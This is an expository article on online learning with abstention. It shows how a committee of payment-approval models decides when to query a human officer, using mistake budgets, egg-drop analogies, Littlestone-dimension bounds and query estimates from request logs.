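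Whether a query is worth making depends on how the remaining models split. Suppose 990 of 1,000 models output "pay" and ten output "refuse". A query might remove only the ten. If the system pays without querying and is wrong, it uses up one allowed mistake, but only ten models remain. If the models split 500 to 500, a query removes 500 whatever the officer answers, and a mistake would remove no more than that. Sayedi and colleagues therefore let the system query when the minority is large and follow the majority when the minority is small.

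### One allowed mistake

For m = 1, the threshold is √k. With 1,000 models, this is about 31.6, so the system queries the supervisor when the minority has at least 32 models and otherwise acts on the majority's answer.

Whichever side is wrong, it is at least as large as the minority, so each query removes at least 32 models. The system can therefore make at most 31 queries before its mistake. The mistake leaves only the minority, which has at most 31 models. The system may make no more mistakes, so it switches to the consensus rule and needs at most 30 more queries. The total is at most 61 queries, compared with 999 if no mistakes are allowed. With k models, the same argument gives at most 2√k queries, √k before the mistake and √k after it.

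A fixed dividing line is slightly wasteful, because a late mistake can leave as many models as an early one. The system does better if it lowers the line after each query. With 1,000 models, it can query at first when the minority has at least 45 models, then at least 44 after one query, 43 after two, and so on. A mistake after q queries leaves at most 44 − q models, which need at most 43 − q further queries. The queries and the mistake together therefore total at most 44, whenever the mistake happens. If no mistake happens, the queries remove at least 45, 44, 43 and so on, and the system runs out of models to remove before the 44th query. Sayedi and colleagues noted that this kind of adjustment lowers the limit from 2√k to about √(2k).

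### The egg-dropping puzzle

The idea comes from a well-known puzzle. You have two identical eggs and a 36-storey building, and you want to know from which floors a dropped egg would break. An egg that survives a drop is undamaged, and an egg that breaks from one floor would break from every higher one. How many drops do you need in the worst case?

The answer is eight, as Boardman (2004) explained in *The Egg-Drop Numbers*. You drop the first egg from floor 8. If it breaks, you try floors 1 to 7 in order with the second egg, which takes at most seven more drops. If it survives, you go up to floor 15, then 21, 26, 30, 33, 35 and 36. Each jump is one floor shorter than the last because you have one fewer drop left for the second egg.

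In the learning problem, a query corresponds to a drop that the egg survives, because it rules out a whole block of candidates. A mistake corresponds to a broken egg, which uses up a scarce resource but leaves only a small block to search. With one egg left, the searcher has to try the floors one by one, just as the consensus rule may have to remove models one by one. A budget of m mistakes therefore corresponds to m + 1 eggs.

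Boardman also worked out how many floors you can cover with T drops and e eggs. Call this number F(T, e). If the first egg breaks, you have T − 1 drops and e − 1 eggs for the floors below. If it survives, you have T − 1 drops and all e eggs for the floors above. Adding the floor you have just tested gives

F(T, e) = F(T − 1, e − 1) + F(T − 1, e) + 1.

The solution is F(T, e) = C(T,1) + C(T,2) + … + C(T,e), where C(T,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from T. Boardman explained this directly by counting sequences of breaks and survivals. Each floor on which eggs might start to break produces its own sequence, with at least one break and at most e, and C(T,i) counts the sequences with i breaks. For eight drops and two eggs, the sum is 8 + 28 = 36.

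### The rule for any budget

For a general budget m, the simpler version of the rule works like this:

1. Let n be the number of survivors and r the number of mistakes still allowed. Set the dividing line at s = n^(r/(r+1)).
2. On each disputed input, count the models on each side. If the minority has at least s models, query. Otherwise, act on the majority's answer.
3. After each round, remove the models that were wrong. After a mistake, lower r by one and work out s again from the models that are left.

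When no mistakes are left, r is 0 and s is 1, so the system queries on every disputed input. (The algorithm as printed in the 2010 paper queries only when the minority is larger than s. With s = 1, the system would then overrule a lone dissenter although it had no mistakes left, so the condition must be "at least s", as it is in the paper's own account of the one-mistake case.)

With 1,000 models and two allowed mistakes, the dividing line starts at 1,000^(2/3) = 100, so the system makes at most ten queries before its first mistake. That mistake leaves at most 99 models, and the new line is √99, or just under 10. Each further query then removes at least ten of the 99, so at most nine can come before the second mistake. The second mistake leaves at most nine models, for which the consensus rule needs at most eight queries, bringing the total to at most 27.

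In general, the system needs at most (m + 1)k^(1/(m+1)) queries. The proof is by induction on m. For m = 0, the formula gives k, and the consensus rule needs only k − 1. Suppose the formula holds for m − 1 mistakes. Before the first mistake, every query removes at least s = k^(m/(m+1)) models, so there are at most k/s = k^(1/(m+1)) queries. After the first mistake, fewer than s models remain and m − 1 more mistakes are allowed. By assumption, the system then needs at most m·s^(1/m) = m·k^(1/(m+1)) more queries, so the total is at most (m + 1)k^(1/(m+1)).

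A higher s means fewer queries before the mistake but leaves more models after it, and the sum k/s + m·s^(1/m) is smallest at s = k^(m/(m+1)). Cao, Chen and Miller (2026), in *Egg Drop Problems*, did the same minimisation for someone who drops each egg at equally spaced floors. They found that e eggs and N floors need at most e·N^(1/e) drops, rounded up, which is the formula above with e = m + 1. For two eggs and 36 floors this is 12, so using equal jumps is simpler to analyse but takes four more drops than Boardman's eight.

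### A limit on queries and mistakes together

Zhang and Chaudhuri found a sharper limit, which counts queries and mistakes together. For k models and a budget of m, their total is at most the largest t for which

C(t,0) + C(t,1) + … + C(t,m+1) ≤ k.

The sum on the left is the number of models an adversary needs to force t rounds that each end in a query or a mistake. If the system has no mistakes left, the adversary needs t + 1 models, since every query removes at least one and one must remain. Otherwise, the adversary sends a request on which the models disagree. If the system queries, the officer answers, say, "pay", and the models that answered "pay" must be enough to force t − 1 further rounds with a budget of m. If the system pays without asking, the correct answer is "refuse", and the models that answered "refuse" must be enough to force t − 1 further rounds with a budget of m − 1.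 (If the system refuses, the correct answer is "pay", which is at least as good for the adversary as a query.) No model is in both groups, so the number of models needed is the total of the two group sizes. Pascal's triangle is built by the same addition rule, which gives the sum above.

The table compares the two limits for 1,000 models, and gives the sharper one for the committee of eight payment models too.

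| Mistakes allowed (m) | Queries, by the simple formula (k = 1,000) | Queries plus mistakes (k = 1,000) | Queries plus mistakes (k = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 999 | 7 |
| 1 | 63 | 44 | 3 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 | 3 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 19 | 10 | 3 |
| 7 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| 9 | 19 | 9 | 3 |

For m = 1 and k = 1,000, the sum is 1 + 44 + 946 = 991 at t = 44 and 1,036 at t = 45, so the limit is 44. Allowing the first mistake saves by far the most queries. The saving is even greater with a million models, where the limit drops from 999,999 with no mistakes allowed to 1,413 with one and 181 with two.

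The simple formula becomes useless for large budgets. At m = 9, it still allows 19 queries, although the majority rule would need none.

Zhang and Chaudhuri proved that the sharper limit is exact for committees of thresholds, such as payment models that each pay up to a different amount. The adversary picks an amount that splits the models into groups of the sizes it needs, and it can do the same within each group because each group is also a set of thresholds. Other committees can need far fewer queries. The 1,000 singletons, for example, need none once one mistake is allowed. Zhang and Chaudhuri call the exact number of queries for a given committee and mistake budget the extended Littlestone dimension.

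A system can stay within the general limit just by counting models. It starts with t from the table. After each query it lowers t by one, and after each mistake it lowers both t and m by one. On each disputed input, it follows the majority if the minority has at most F(t, m) models, and otherwise queries the supervisor. With 1,000 models and m = 2, t is 18 and F(18, 2) is 171, so at first it queries only if the minority has at least 172 models.

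To see why this works, suppose the number of survivors is at most F(t + 1, m + 1). A mistake leaves at most F(t, m) of them. A query removes at least F(t, m) + 1, which by Boardman's equation leaves at most F(t, m + 1). In both cases the condition still holds with the new values of t and m, and when t reaches 0 only one model can remain. The limit for k models is therefore exactly one less than the number of drops that a k-storey building requires with m + 1 eggs. For example, a building of 1,000 storeys takes 45 drops with two eggs, so a committee of 1,000 models with one mistake allowed makes at most 44 queries and mistakes in total. For very large k, *An O(log N) Time Algorithm for the Generalized Egg Dropping Problem* (Papadopoulos, 2026) gives a method of finding the number of drops whose running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of floors.

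The last two rows for 1,000 models both total nine. A system that follows the majority throughout can make nine mistakes, while one with a budget of seven mistakes makes at most seven and, if it makes them all, two queries. With eight models, the gain is proportionally larger, because the system makes at most one mistake and two queries instead of up to three mistakes.

In the payment example from the beginning, five of the eight models vote to pay £4,000 to a supplier's new bank account and three vote to refuse. With m = 1 and t = 3, the system queries only when the minority has at least four models, so it pays, and the evening review reveals the mistake. Three models remain, and no further mistakes are allowed. When two of them vote to make the two payments of £6,000, the system queries the officer, who answers "refuse". The system has made one mistake and one query, whereas the consensus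 rule would have made two queries and the majority rule two mistakes.

The simpler rule, with its line at √8 or about 2.8, would have queried the £4,000 payment and then paid out the £12,000. It would have made the same number of mistakes and queries, but the company would have lost three times as much. To protect itself, the company could have the system query every disputed payment above, say, £5,000. But if most disputes then involved large payments, the number of queries could again reach k − 1.

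### Choosing the budget from costs

Suppose that every mistake costs as much as c queries. With a total of t queries and mistakes, of which at most m are mistakes, the cost in the worst case is at most

t + (c − 1)m.

The table shows this for 1,000 models. The omitted budgets are never better than the ones shown, provided that a mistake is worse than a query.

| Mistakes allowed (m) | Worst case | Cost if c = 10 | Best budget when c is |
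|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 queries | 999 | above 956 |
| 1 | 43 queries, 1 mistake | 53 | 27 to 956 |
| 2 | 16 queries, 2 mistakes | 36 | 7 to 27 |
| 3 | 9 queries, 3 mistakes | 39 | 3 to 7 |
| 4 | 6 queries, 4 mistakes | 46 | 1⅓ to 3 |
| 7 | 2 queries, 7 mistakes | 72 | 1 to 1⅓ |

If a mistake is as bad as ten queries, allowing two mistakes is best. If a query takes up £3 of the officer's time and a wrong payment loses £300 on average, c is 100 and the company should allow one mistake. If a wrong payment loses £3,000 on average, c is 1,000 and the company should allow none.

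Allowing zero mistakes is the best choice once preventing a mistake is worth enough queries, and this threshold rises with the size of the committee. In general, it is k minus the query limit for one mistake, which gives 8 − 3 = 5 queries per mistake for eight models and 998,587 for a million. A strict ban on mistakes can therefore require many more queries with a large committee, and a company that insists on one in effect values preventing a single mistake at nearly as many queries as it has models. These thresholds use the limits that cover every committee of a given size. If the company knows that its own committee can never cause more than, say, 20 queries under the consensus rule, zero mistakes is the best choice once preventing a mistake is worth more than 20 queries.

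A fixed budget doesn't quite minimize the total cost, because it doesn't depend on how many queries the system has already made. The company can instead calculate N(C), the largest committee that the system can handle for a total cost of at most C. If c = 10, then N(C) = N(C − 1) + N(C − 10) + 1, where N(0) = 1 and N is 0 for negative costs. The system follows the majority when the minority has at most N(C − 10) models and queries the supervisor otherwise, subtracting each cost from C as it arises. N(33) is 929 and N(34) is 1,110, so the total cost for 1,000 models is at most 34, slightly less than the 36 for a budget of two mistakes.

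These sums leave out the cost of the feedback. That is reasonable if the officer learns of mistakes without looking for them, for example when suppliers complain. But if the officer has to review every disputed payment to find them, the reviews can use up the saving.

In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) set penalties from the start: up to 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount, at most 1, for abstaining. They observe that KWIK would be a special case of their framework, with an infinite penalty for mistakes and a finite one for abstentions, if the learner received the correct answer in every round. In their own setting, it doesn't receive the answer when it abstains. A fixed mistake budget does not strictly fit their framework, though they say it comes very close if the penalty for a mistake depends on the number of rounds. With a finite committee,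 the consensus rule can be best even when the penalty for a mistake, c, is finite. Any rule that sometimes makes a mistake incurs a total penalty of at least c in the worst case, so c = k is always enough.

### Committees too large to count

All these rules compare the number of models on each side, which takes too long when there are billions of them. Sayedi and colleagues suggested estimating the split from a random sample of survivors. They worked this out for linear separators, which are models that give each feature of an input a weight and answer "yes" if the weighted sum is positive. There are infinitely many possible weightings, so the system measures the volume they occupy instead of counting them. If the correct answers leave some room for error around the dividing line, a minimum volume of weightings always survives. Let R be the starting volume divided by this minimum. The system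 follows the majority when the minority's share of the volume is below about 1/R^(1/m). Each mistake then shrinks the volume by a factor of at least R^(1/m), which can happen at most m times. The system makes at most on the order of R^(1/m) log R queries. These limits hold with high probability because the system relies on samples.

For some committees, the system can avoid both counting and sampling. Suppose a company has a list of 30 warning signs, such as a new bank account or a changed address. The company refuses any request that shows at least one sign that matters, but the system doesn't know which signs matter. There are 2³⁰ possible sets of signs that matter, so the committee has about a billion models, which are functions called monotone disjunctions. With 15 allowed mistakes, the simple formula gives at most 58 queries, but the system would have to evaluate a billion models on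 each request.

Sayedi and colleagues found a much faster method that also needs fewer queries. The system sorts the signs into those that matter, those that don't, and those not yet settled. It refuses any request that shows a sign that matters, and pays if the request shows only signs that don't. If exactly one sign is unsettled and the rest don't matter, it queries the supervisor, and the answer settles that sign. If two or more are unsettled, it refuses. When that refusal is a mistake, none of the request's signs matters, so the mistake settles at least two of them.

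For n signs, the system makes at most n/2 mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it makes at most n − 2M queries. With 30 signs, this could mean 30 queries and no mistakes, or 15 mistakes and no queries. A system that always has to act can make 30 mistakes. In the payment case, the method also refuses whenever it acts in doubt, so it may turn away honest suppliers but never pays a request it should have refused.

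A refinement lowers the maximum number of mistakes to n/3. When a request shows exactly two uncertain signs and nothing else of interest, the system queries. If the answer is "refuse", it records that at least one of the pair matters. If it later mistakenly refuses a request that shows one sign from the pair and another uncertain sign, then neither of those signs matters and the other sign in the pair does. Each mistake therefore settles at least three signs, so with 30 signs the system makes at most ten mistakes. With M mistakes, it makes at most 3n/2 − 3M queries, which for 30 signs is 45 if there are no mistakes.

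In *Learning Disjunctions*, Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013) gave a fast method that, for any fixed fraction ε, makes at most εn mistakes with a number of queries proportional to n. The constant of proportionality is doubly exponential in 1/ε, meaning that its exponent also grows exponentially, so allowing very few mistakes still takes a great many queries. They also proved that if the number of mistakes grows more slowly than n/log n, the number of queries must grow faster than any fixed power of n. The general rule reaches n/log n mistakes with about n² queries, but it takes exponential time. Their fastest comparable method runs in polynomial time but makes slightly more mistakes, by a factor of log log n.

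## Estimating the query count of a particular committee

The limit of k − 1 queries can be far above the true worst case, because it depends only on the committee's size and not on which models disagree on which inputs. Suppose a company has ten suppliers, the right answer to a request depends only on which supplier is asking, and there are two possible answers. If the committee contains one model for every combination of answers, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models, so the limit is 1,023 queries. But the system can query at most ten times, because the officer's answer about a supplier settles every later request from it.

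### The extended Littlestone dimension

Zhang and Chaudhuri define the exact worst case through a game between the system and an adversary. The adversary's plan is a tree in which each branching point is an input and each end point is a model that agrees with all the answers on the path to it. The adversary starts at the top and sends the input there. If the system acts, the adversary declares the other answer correct. If the system queries, the adversary gives the answer it chose in advance for that point. The game then follows the branch for that answer. Each round therefore adds a mistake or a query, until the game reaches an end point.

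For a mistake budget m, the value of a tree is the length of its shortest path with at most m mistakes. The extended Littlestone dimension, written here as E(V, m), is the highest value of any tree for a set of survivors V. It equals the smallest total of queries and mistakes that a deterministic system can guarantee while making at most m mistakes. For m = 0, it is the consensus rule's worst-case number of queries.

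For m = 0, there is a simple recursion. If V has one model, E(V, 0) = 0. Otherwise,

E(V, 0) = 1 + the largest E(V′, 0),

where V′ ranges over the groups of survivors that a single query could leave.

Take four payment models with limits of £1,000, £2,000, £3,000 and £4,000:

- One model needs no queries.
- With two neighbouring limits, a query leaves one model, so the value is 1 + 0 = 1.
- With three, a query leaves one or two models, so the value is 1 + 1 = 2.
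- With four, a query leaves one, two or three models, so the value is 1 + 2 = 3.

The adversary reaches three by sending requests for £1,500, £2,500 and £3,500, all of which the officer approves.

The committee with every combination of answers for ten suppliers has 1,024 models. Each query splits the models evenly, so the first leaves 512, which cover every combination for the other nine suppliers. The value falls by one with each query, so it starts at 10. No committee of 1,024 yes-or-no models can have a lower value, since the officer's answer may always match the larger side and leave at least half of the models. A committee of k models therefore needs between log₂ k and k − 1 queries in the worst case.

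With mistakes allowed, the adversary has to prepare for both of the system's options. It picks an input and the answer it will give if the system queries. Let A be the survivors that gave this answer and B the others. Then

E(V, m) = 1 + the largest possible value of min(E(A, m), E(B, m − 1)).

With the four payment limits and one allowed mistake, requesting £1,500 no longer helps the adversary, because the system pays, and if that is wrong, only one model remains. The adversary does better by requesting £2,500, which splits the models two against two, and the value is 2.

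The table gives the worst-case total of queries and mistakes for three committees of the same size.

| Committee of 1,024 models | No mistakes allowed | One mistake allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limits (thresholds) | 1,023 | 44 |
| One stolen account (singletons) | 1,023 | 1 |
| Every combination of ten answers | 10 | 10 |

Allowing a mistake avoids many queries with the first two committees, but only one with the third.

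### The optimal algorithm and its cost

Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm, SOA.DK, extends Littlestone's optimal algorithm to a learner that can answer "don't know". With no mistakes left, it follows the consensus rule. On a disputed input with mistakes still allowed, it works out three numbers:

- for paying, the dimension of the models that answered "refuse", with one less mistake allowed;
- for refusing, the dimension of the models that answered "pay", with one less mistake allowed;
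- for querying, the larger of the two groups' dimensions, with the budget unchanged.

It then takes the option with the smallest number, so its total of queries and mistakes never exceeds the committee's dimension.

This can mean following a small minority of the models. Suppose one mistake is allowed and the surviving models disagree about a foreign invoice. The 100 models that answer "pay" differ only in their payment limits, and the 1,024 that answer "refuse" cover every combination of answers for ten suppliers. If the system refuses and is wrong, it may need 99 more queries to find the right limit. If it pays and is wrong, it needs at most ten. If it queries, the worst case is 13 more queries and mistakes. SOA.DK therefore pays, whereas the rules that only count models would query.

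The dimension is hard to compute. Its value for one group of models depends on its values for all the groups that a query could leave. A program can store and reuse each result, but k models form up to 2ᵏ − 1 groups, which is about a million for 20 models and about 10³⁰ for 100. Some committees have far fewer groups to consider. With payment limits, for example, the remaining models always form a run of neighbouring limits, and 1,000 limits have only 500,500 such runs.

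For a large committee without such a structure, a rough search can help estimate the worst-case number of queries. The search starts from the full committee and repeatedly picks the input and answer that remove the fewest models, until one model is left. An adversary could force one query for each step, so the worst case is at least the number of steps. It is at most the smaller of k − 1 and the number of distinct inputs.

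### When inputs arrive at random

An adversary can force 999 queries from a committee of 1,000 payment limits, but random requests would lead to very few. Suppose the amounts are drawn independently from a uniform distribution. The surviving models can disagree on a request only if it falls between the highest amount so far that the policy allows and the lowest that it forbids. The new request then becomes the highest allowed amount or the lowest forbidden one. At most two of the first t requests hold these positions, and every order of arrival is equally likely, so the probability that the latest request is one of them is at most 2/t.

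The first request can cause at most one query, so the expected number over 1,000 requests is at most

1 + 2/2 + 2/3 + … + 2/1,000,

which is just under 14. Over a million requests it is under 28, and each doubling of the run adds at most about 1.4. The amounts don't have to be uniform, since the argument uses only the random order.

Random inputs help much less with singletons. Suppose 1,000 suppliers are equally likely to send each request and one of their accounts is stolen. Until the stolen account sends a request, every supplier's first request causes a query. The expected number of queries over the first 1,000 requests is about 430.

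The two committees differ in how many past answers it takes to determine the survivors. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, call the smallest set of past inputs whose answers determine them the version space compression set. For payment limits, this set has at most two members, the highest allowed amount and the lowest forbidden one. For singletons, it includes every supplier seen so far, until the stolen account appears. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) equates the set's size with a quantity from the theory of teaching, the fewest examples from which a learner could work out the right answers on all those inputs.

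A step in a proof by Wiener and colleagues extends the 2/t argument to any committee. An input that would cause a query if it came last must belong to the compression set of the whole sequence. So if the compression set for t inputs has c members on average, the t-th input causes a query with probability at most c/t.

These results come from active learning, where the consensus rule is called CAL after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, who published it in 1994. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes the rule's principle as never requesting an answer that follows from earlier answers.

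Much of this literature uses another measure, the disagreement coefficient. Models that each differ from the correct one on at most a fraction r of inputs disagree with one another on some total fraction of inputs. The coefficient is the largest ratio of that total to r, for r above some minimum. Payment limits that each differ from the correct one on at most 1% of requests lie just above or below it, and together they disagree on up to 2%, so the coefficient is 2. Any two of the 1,000 singletons differ on only 0.2% of suppliers, but together they disagree on every supplier, so the coefficient is 500.

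Wiener and colleagues proved that the two measures lead to the same conclusion about growth. For committees of finite VC dimension (a standard measure of complexity, which is finite for every finite committee), the number of queries grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs exactly when the compression set does. The same holds for the disagreement coefficient as r shrinks. However, their explicit limit on the number of queries has large constants. For payment limits and 1,000 requests, it is about 9,700 queries at 95% confidence, more than the number of requests. The limit is therefore useful for identifying committees whose query counts will grow slowly, but not for estimating how many queries the officer will have to answer in a week.

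### Training first, then deploying

Some systems learn from a batch of past cases and then stop learning. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied such a system under the requirement that it never be wrong. It applies the consensus rule to the models that fit all n training examples. If the examples and later inputs are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the fraction of inputs it declines is at most

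(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

If the number of possible inputs is smaller than the number of models, it replaces k. For 1,000 models, 100,000 training examples and δ = 1%, the system declines at most 0.7% of later requests.

The formula grows with k itself, whereas comparable results for learners that must always act grow only with the logarithm of k. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that this dependence on k is unavoidable in general. They constructed a distribution for singletons on which the system may decline about k/(8n) of inputs, so their limit is within a constant factor of the best possible.

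A system that has stopped learning keeps referring requests to the officer at the same rate for as long as it runs. At 0.7%, it would refer 70,000 out of ten million requests. The consensus rule learns from each answer, so it would make at most 999 referrals.

### Infinite committees

Suppose the payment limit could be any real number between £1,000 and £2,000. The adversary sends a request for £1,500, then keeps splitting the interval that remains. It can do this forever, because infinitely many limits remain whatever the officer answers. The system can use up a budget of mistakes, but after that it has to query every time, so the extended Littlestone dimension is infinite for every finite m. Real payments come in whole pence, which leaves about 100,000 possible limits, but a cap of about 100,000 queries isn't much more useful than no cap.

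If no mistakes are allowed, every infinite committee of yes-or-no models has this problem. Any disputed input leaves infinitely many models on at least one side, and the officer's answer may favour that side. Allowing mistakes helps some infinite committees. Zhang and Chaudhuri considered an unlimited set of inputs with at most l exceptions, such as an endless stream of new accounts of which at most l are fraudulent. If l mistakes are allowed, the system needs no queries, because it can treat every account as genuine until it learns otherwise. If only l − 1 are allowed, the adversary can force any number of queries.

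The restriction to yes-or-no answers matters too. Balsubramani describes an infinite class with numerical answers for which the system needs only n queries and makes no mistakes. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the input's n features, with unknown weights and no noise. The system queries unless the new input is a linear combination of inputs it has already asked about, in which case it can calculate the answer. At most n inputs can be linearly independent, so the system makes at most n queries.

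Random inputs keep the query count low for some infinite committees but not all. The 2/t argument works for infinitely many payment limits just as it does for 1,000. But El-Yaniv and Wiener found a case where a learner of straight-line boundaries has to decline everything. The inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with "yes" on one and "no" on the other. However many examples the learner has seen, the lines that fit those examples all agree only inside the polygons that the examples form. A new point on either arc falls outside that arc's polygon, so some line that fits the examples puts it on the wrong side.

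When inputs come from a mixture of finitely many Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, the compression set grows much more slowly, as (log n)^d, so the fraction of inputs that the system declines still falls towards zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener also found a way to run the consensus rule for linear boundaries without listing any models. The program adds the new input to the past examples, first with the answer "yes" and then with "no". If each version has a linear boundary that fits it, the surviving models disagree and the system declines.

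### Asking for help without a cap

Many realistic problems have no finite cap on queries, so some researchers aim for queries that become rarer over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) studies an agent in a world with infinitely many possible states. The agent's actions affect which states come next, some errors are permanent, and nobody resets the world after a failure. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings but can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state.

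The task is impossible without help. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" example, an agent must choose between two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot know which is which without trying one, and trying one permanently determines its reward.

Even a mentor isn't enough if the agent never meets the same state twice and can't apply what it learned in one state to another. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume "local generalization", meaning that what the agent learns in one state carries over to others, but less reliably the further away they are by some measure of distance. They also assume that the agent knows a class of possible policies that meets the usual conditions for online learning. Their agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks the mentor when its state is too unlike those it has met before.

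Both the number of queries and the agent's total shortfall in reward against the mentor provably grow more slowly than the number of steps T. The agent therefore does almost as well as the mentor on average and asks less and less often. But both totals can keep growing. If queries grew as √T, for instance, there would be about 1,000 in the first million steps and 10,000 in the first hundred million.

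The guarantee is also weak when states have many dimensions. For n dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 in one dimension and 530,000 in ten. The result applies when nobody can write down a finite committee that is sure to contain a correct model.

### Estimating queries from a log

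A company with a finite committee and a record of past requests can estimate its own query count as follows:

1. Replay the log in its original order, starting with the full committee, and count the queries. If the log lacks correct answers, the officer needs to supply them only for these queries.
2. Shuffle the log many times and replay each version. The average shows how queries would build up if requests arrived in random order.
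3. Count the requests that at least one model gets wrong while getting every other request in the log right. Divide by the length of the log to estimate how often the next request will cause a query.
4. Count the survivors after the full log. If s are left, there can be at most s − 1 more queries, whatever arrives.

Step 3 uses the same reasoning as the 2/t argument. If a request came last in the log, it would cause a query exactly when some model fails on that request and no other. Suppose a log of 50,000 requests contains 30 such requests. The estimated rate is then 0.06%, or about six queries in the next 10,000 requests. If the mix of requests stays the same, the expected rate can only fall as the system learns.

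Comparing the first two steps can show that the mix of requests is changing. When the log is shuffled, most queries come early, and with payment limits the second half of a long log should cause only one or two. If the original order produces many late queries and the shuffled versions don't, new kinds of request have been arriving and the estimate from step 3 is probably too low.

The estimate can also be zero when many queries are still to come. If the company with eight payment models has only domestic requests in its log, the three models that differ only on foreign invoices all survive and cause no queries in any replay, so step 3 may well give zero. The first foreign invoices could then cause two queries, which only step 4 allows for.

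If the company can say how far the mix of requests might change, it can adjust the estimate. If no kind of request becomes more than five times as common, the query rate can rise at most fivefold. If up to 1% of requests are of kinds missing from the log, those requests can add up to 100 expected queries per 10,000 requests, though the cap of s − 1 still applies. Neither adjustment covers a fraudster who looks for requests on which the models disagree.

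A log from before deployment also leaves out requests that the system's decisions will prompt. The company can repeat the estimate on requests that arrive after deployment, but until then the cap from step 4 is the safer guide to how much of the officer's time to reserve.

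## When no model is always right

If no committee member is right on every input, the consensus rule can run out of models, which is a visible failure. It can also fail silently if all the remaining models make the same error, because the system then acts without querying the supervisor.

Suppose the company's board decides in June that every payment to one subsidiary needs a director's signature. All eight payment models date from May and output "pay" for these requests. Because they agree, the system could make such payments for years without querying the supervisor. An evening review would remove all eight models, which would reveal the failure.

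A single error by a good model can also lead to silent errors. Suppose two models are left. Model A will be wrong about one request in the run, and model B pays every foreign invoice, including the forged ones. If A makes its error before any forged foreign invoice arrives, and B is right about that request, the officer's answer removes A. The system then pays every forged foreign invoice without asking the officer.

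### When the best model errs a few times

The system can avoid this by keeping each model on its list until the officer has contradicted it ℓ + 1 times, where ℓ is an upper bound on the number of errors the best model makes in the whole run. It still queries the officer whenever two models on the list disagree.

The best model always stays on the list, so the system makes a mistake only when the best model errs too. The system therefore makes at most ℓ mistakes, even though it gets feedback only on request. Each query reveals an error by at least one model on the list. The best model can have at most ℓ revealed errors and each of the others at most ℓ + 1, so the number of queries is at most (k − 1)(ℓ + 1) + ℓ, which equals k(ℓ + 1) − 1. For the eight payment models and ℓ = 1, that is at most 15 queries and one mistake. When ℓ = 0, the rule reduces to the consensus rule, and the limit on queries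 is again k − 1.

No rule can guarantee fewer than ℓ mistakes with a limited number of queries. Zhang and Chaudhuri proved this using the endless stream of new accounts described earlier and a committee of one model, which would approve every request. Suppose ℓ = 1, so the model may be wrong once, and the system is allowed no mistakes. If the system pays a new supplier, the adversary makes that supplier the fraudulent one. If it refuses, the adversary makes the supplier genuine. Either choice is a mistake, so the system has to query. The officer answers "pay", but the model may still be wrong once, so the system has to query again for the next new supplier, and this can continue without limit.

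For larger ℓ, suppose the system may make m mistakes, with m less than ℓ. The adversary makes every action wrong in the same way and has the officer answer "pay" to every query. After m mistakes, the model has made at most m errors and could still make another, so from then on the system has to query about every new supplier. Free feedback doesn't help, because it covers only suppliers that have already written. The argument holds only if new inputs never run out.

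Zhang and Chaudhuri proved the same result for systems that act at random. Suppose ℓ is 10 and the system may make nine mistakes on average. The adversary knows the system's probabilities but not its choices, and it uses one of the model's errors whenever the system is more than 91% likely to pay. This can happen at most nine times, since ten would bring the expected number of mistakes above nine. On all other requests, the system pays with a probability of at most 91%. It can rarely refuse these requests, because refusing them is a mistake, so in the long run it queries the officer on at least 9% of requests.

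For some infinite committees, the system must be allowed even more mistakes. Zhang and Chaudhuri gave examples with Littlestone dimension d where the adversary can force endless queries unless the system is allowed at least ℓ + d mistakes.

### Allowing more mistakes than the best model makes

With free feedback, a budget above ℓ reduces the number of queries. To prove a limit, Zhang and Chaudhuri enlarged the committee. For each model, they added every variant that gives the opposite answer on at most ℓ inputs. One of these variants is always right, so the results for the realizable case apply to the larger committee.

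The larger committee can be infinite, but only its answers on the inputs that arrive matter. Write S(t, j) for C(t,0) + C(t,1) + … + C(t,j). Over t inputs, the variants of one model can produce at most S(t, ℓ) different patterns of answers, one for each way of placing up to ℓ errors. The whole committee can therefore produce at most k·S(t, ℓ) patterns, and this number takes the place of k in the earlier limit. The total of queries and mistakes is at most the largest t for which

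S(t, m + 1) ≤ k·S(t, ℓ).

For m at least ℓ, Zhang and Chaudhuri simplified this to

e(m + 1)k^(1/(m+1−ℓ)),

where e is about 2.718. The table compares the two for ten models when the best one errs once.

| Mistakes allowed (m) | Simplified limit | Sharper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 54 | 19 |
| 2 | about 26 | 7 |
| 3 | about 23 | 6 |

The patient rule already achieves the 19 in the first row, since 10 × 2 − 1 = 19. One mistake beyond the unavoidable one cuts the total to seven, and more mistakes barely reduce it further.

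Zhang and Chaudhuri's own algorithm for this case needs the extended Littlestone dimension of the enlarged committee, which is hard to compute. The system can meet the sharper limit by scoring the models instead. For ℓ = 1, the scoring works like this:

1. Set t to the limit in the table.
2. When a request arrives, work out a score for "pay" and one for "refuse". A model with no recorded error adds t + 1 to the answer it gave and 1 to the other answer. A model with one recorded error adds 1 to the answer it gave. Ignore models with two.
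3. If the lower score is below S(t, m), act on the answer with the higher score. Otherwise, query.
4. After a query or a mistake, record which models were wrong and lower t by one. After a mistake, lower m by one too.

With ten models and m = 2, t starts at 7 and S(7, 2) is 29. If two models disagree with the other eight, their answer scores 2 × 8 + 8 = 24, which is below 29, so the system follows the majority. If three disagree, their answer scores 3 × 8 + 7 = 31, so the system queries. The rule works because the two answers' scores always add up to less than S(t, m) + S(t, m + 1). If neither score is below S(t, m), both must be below S(t, m + 1), which leaves few enough possibilities for a query to be safe.

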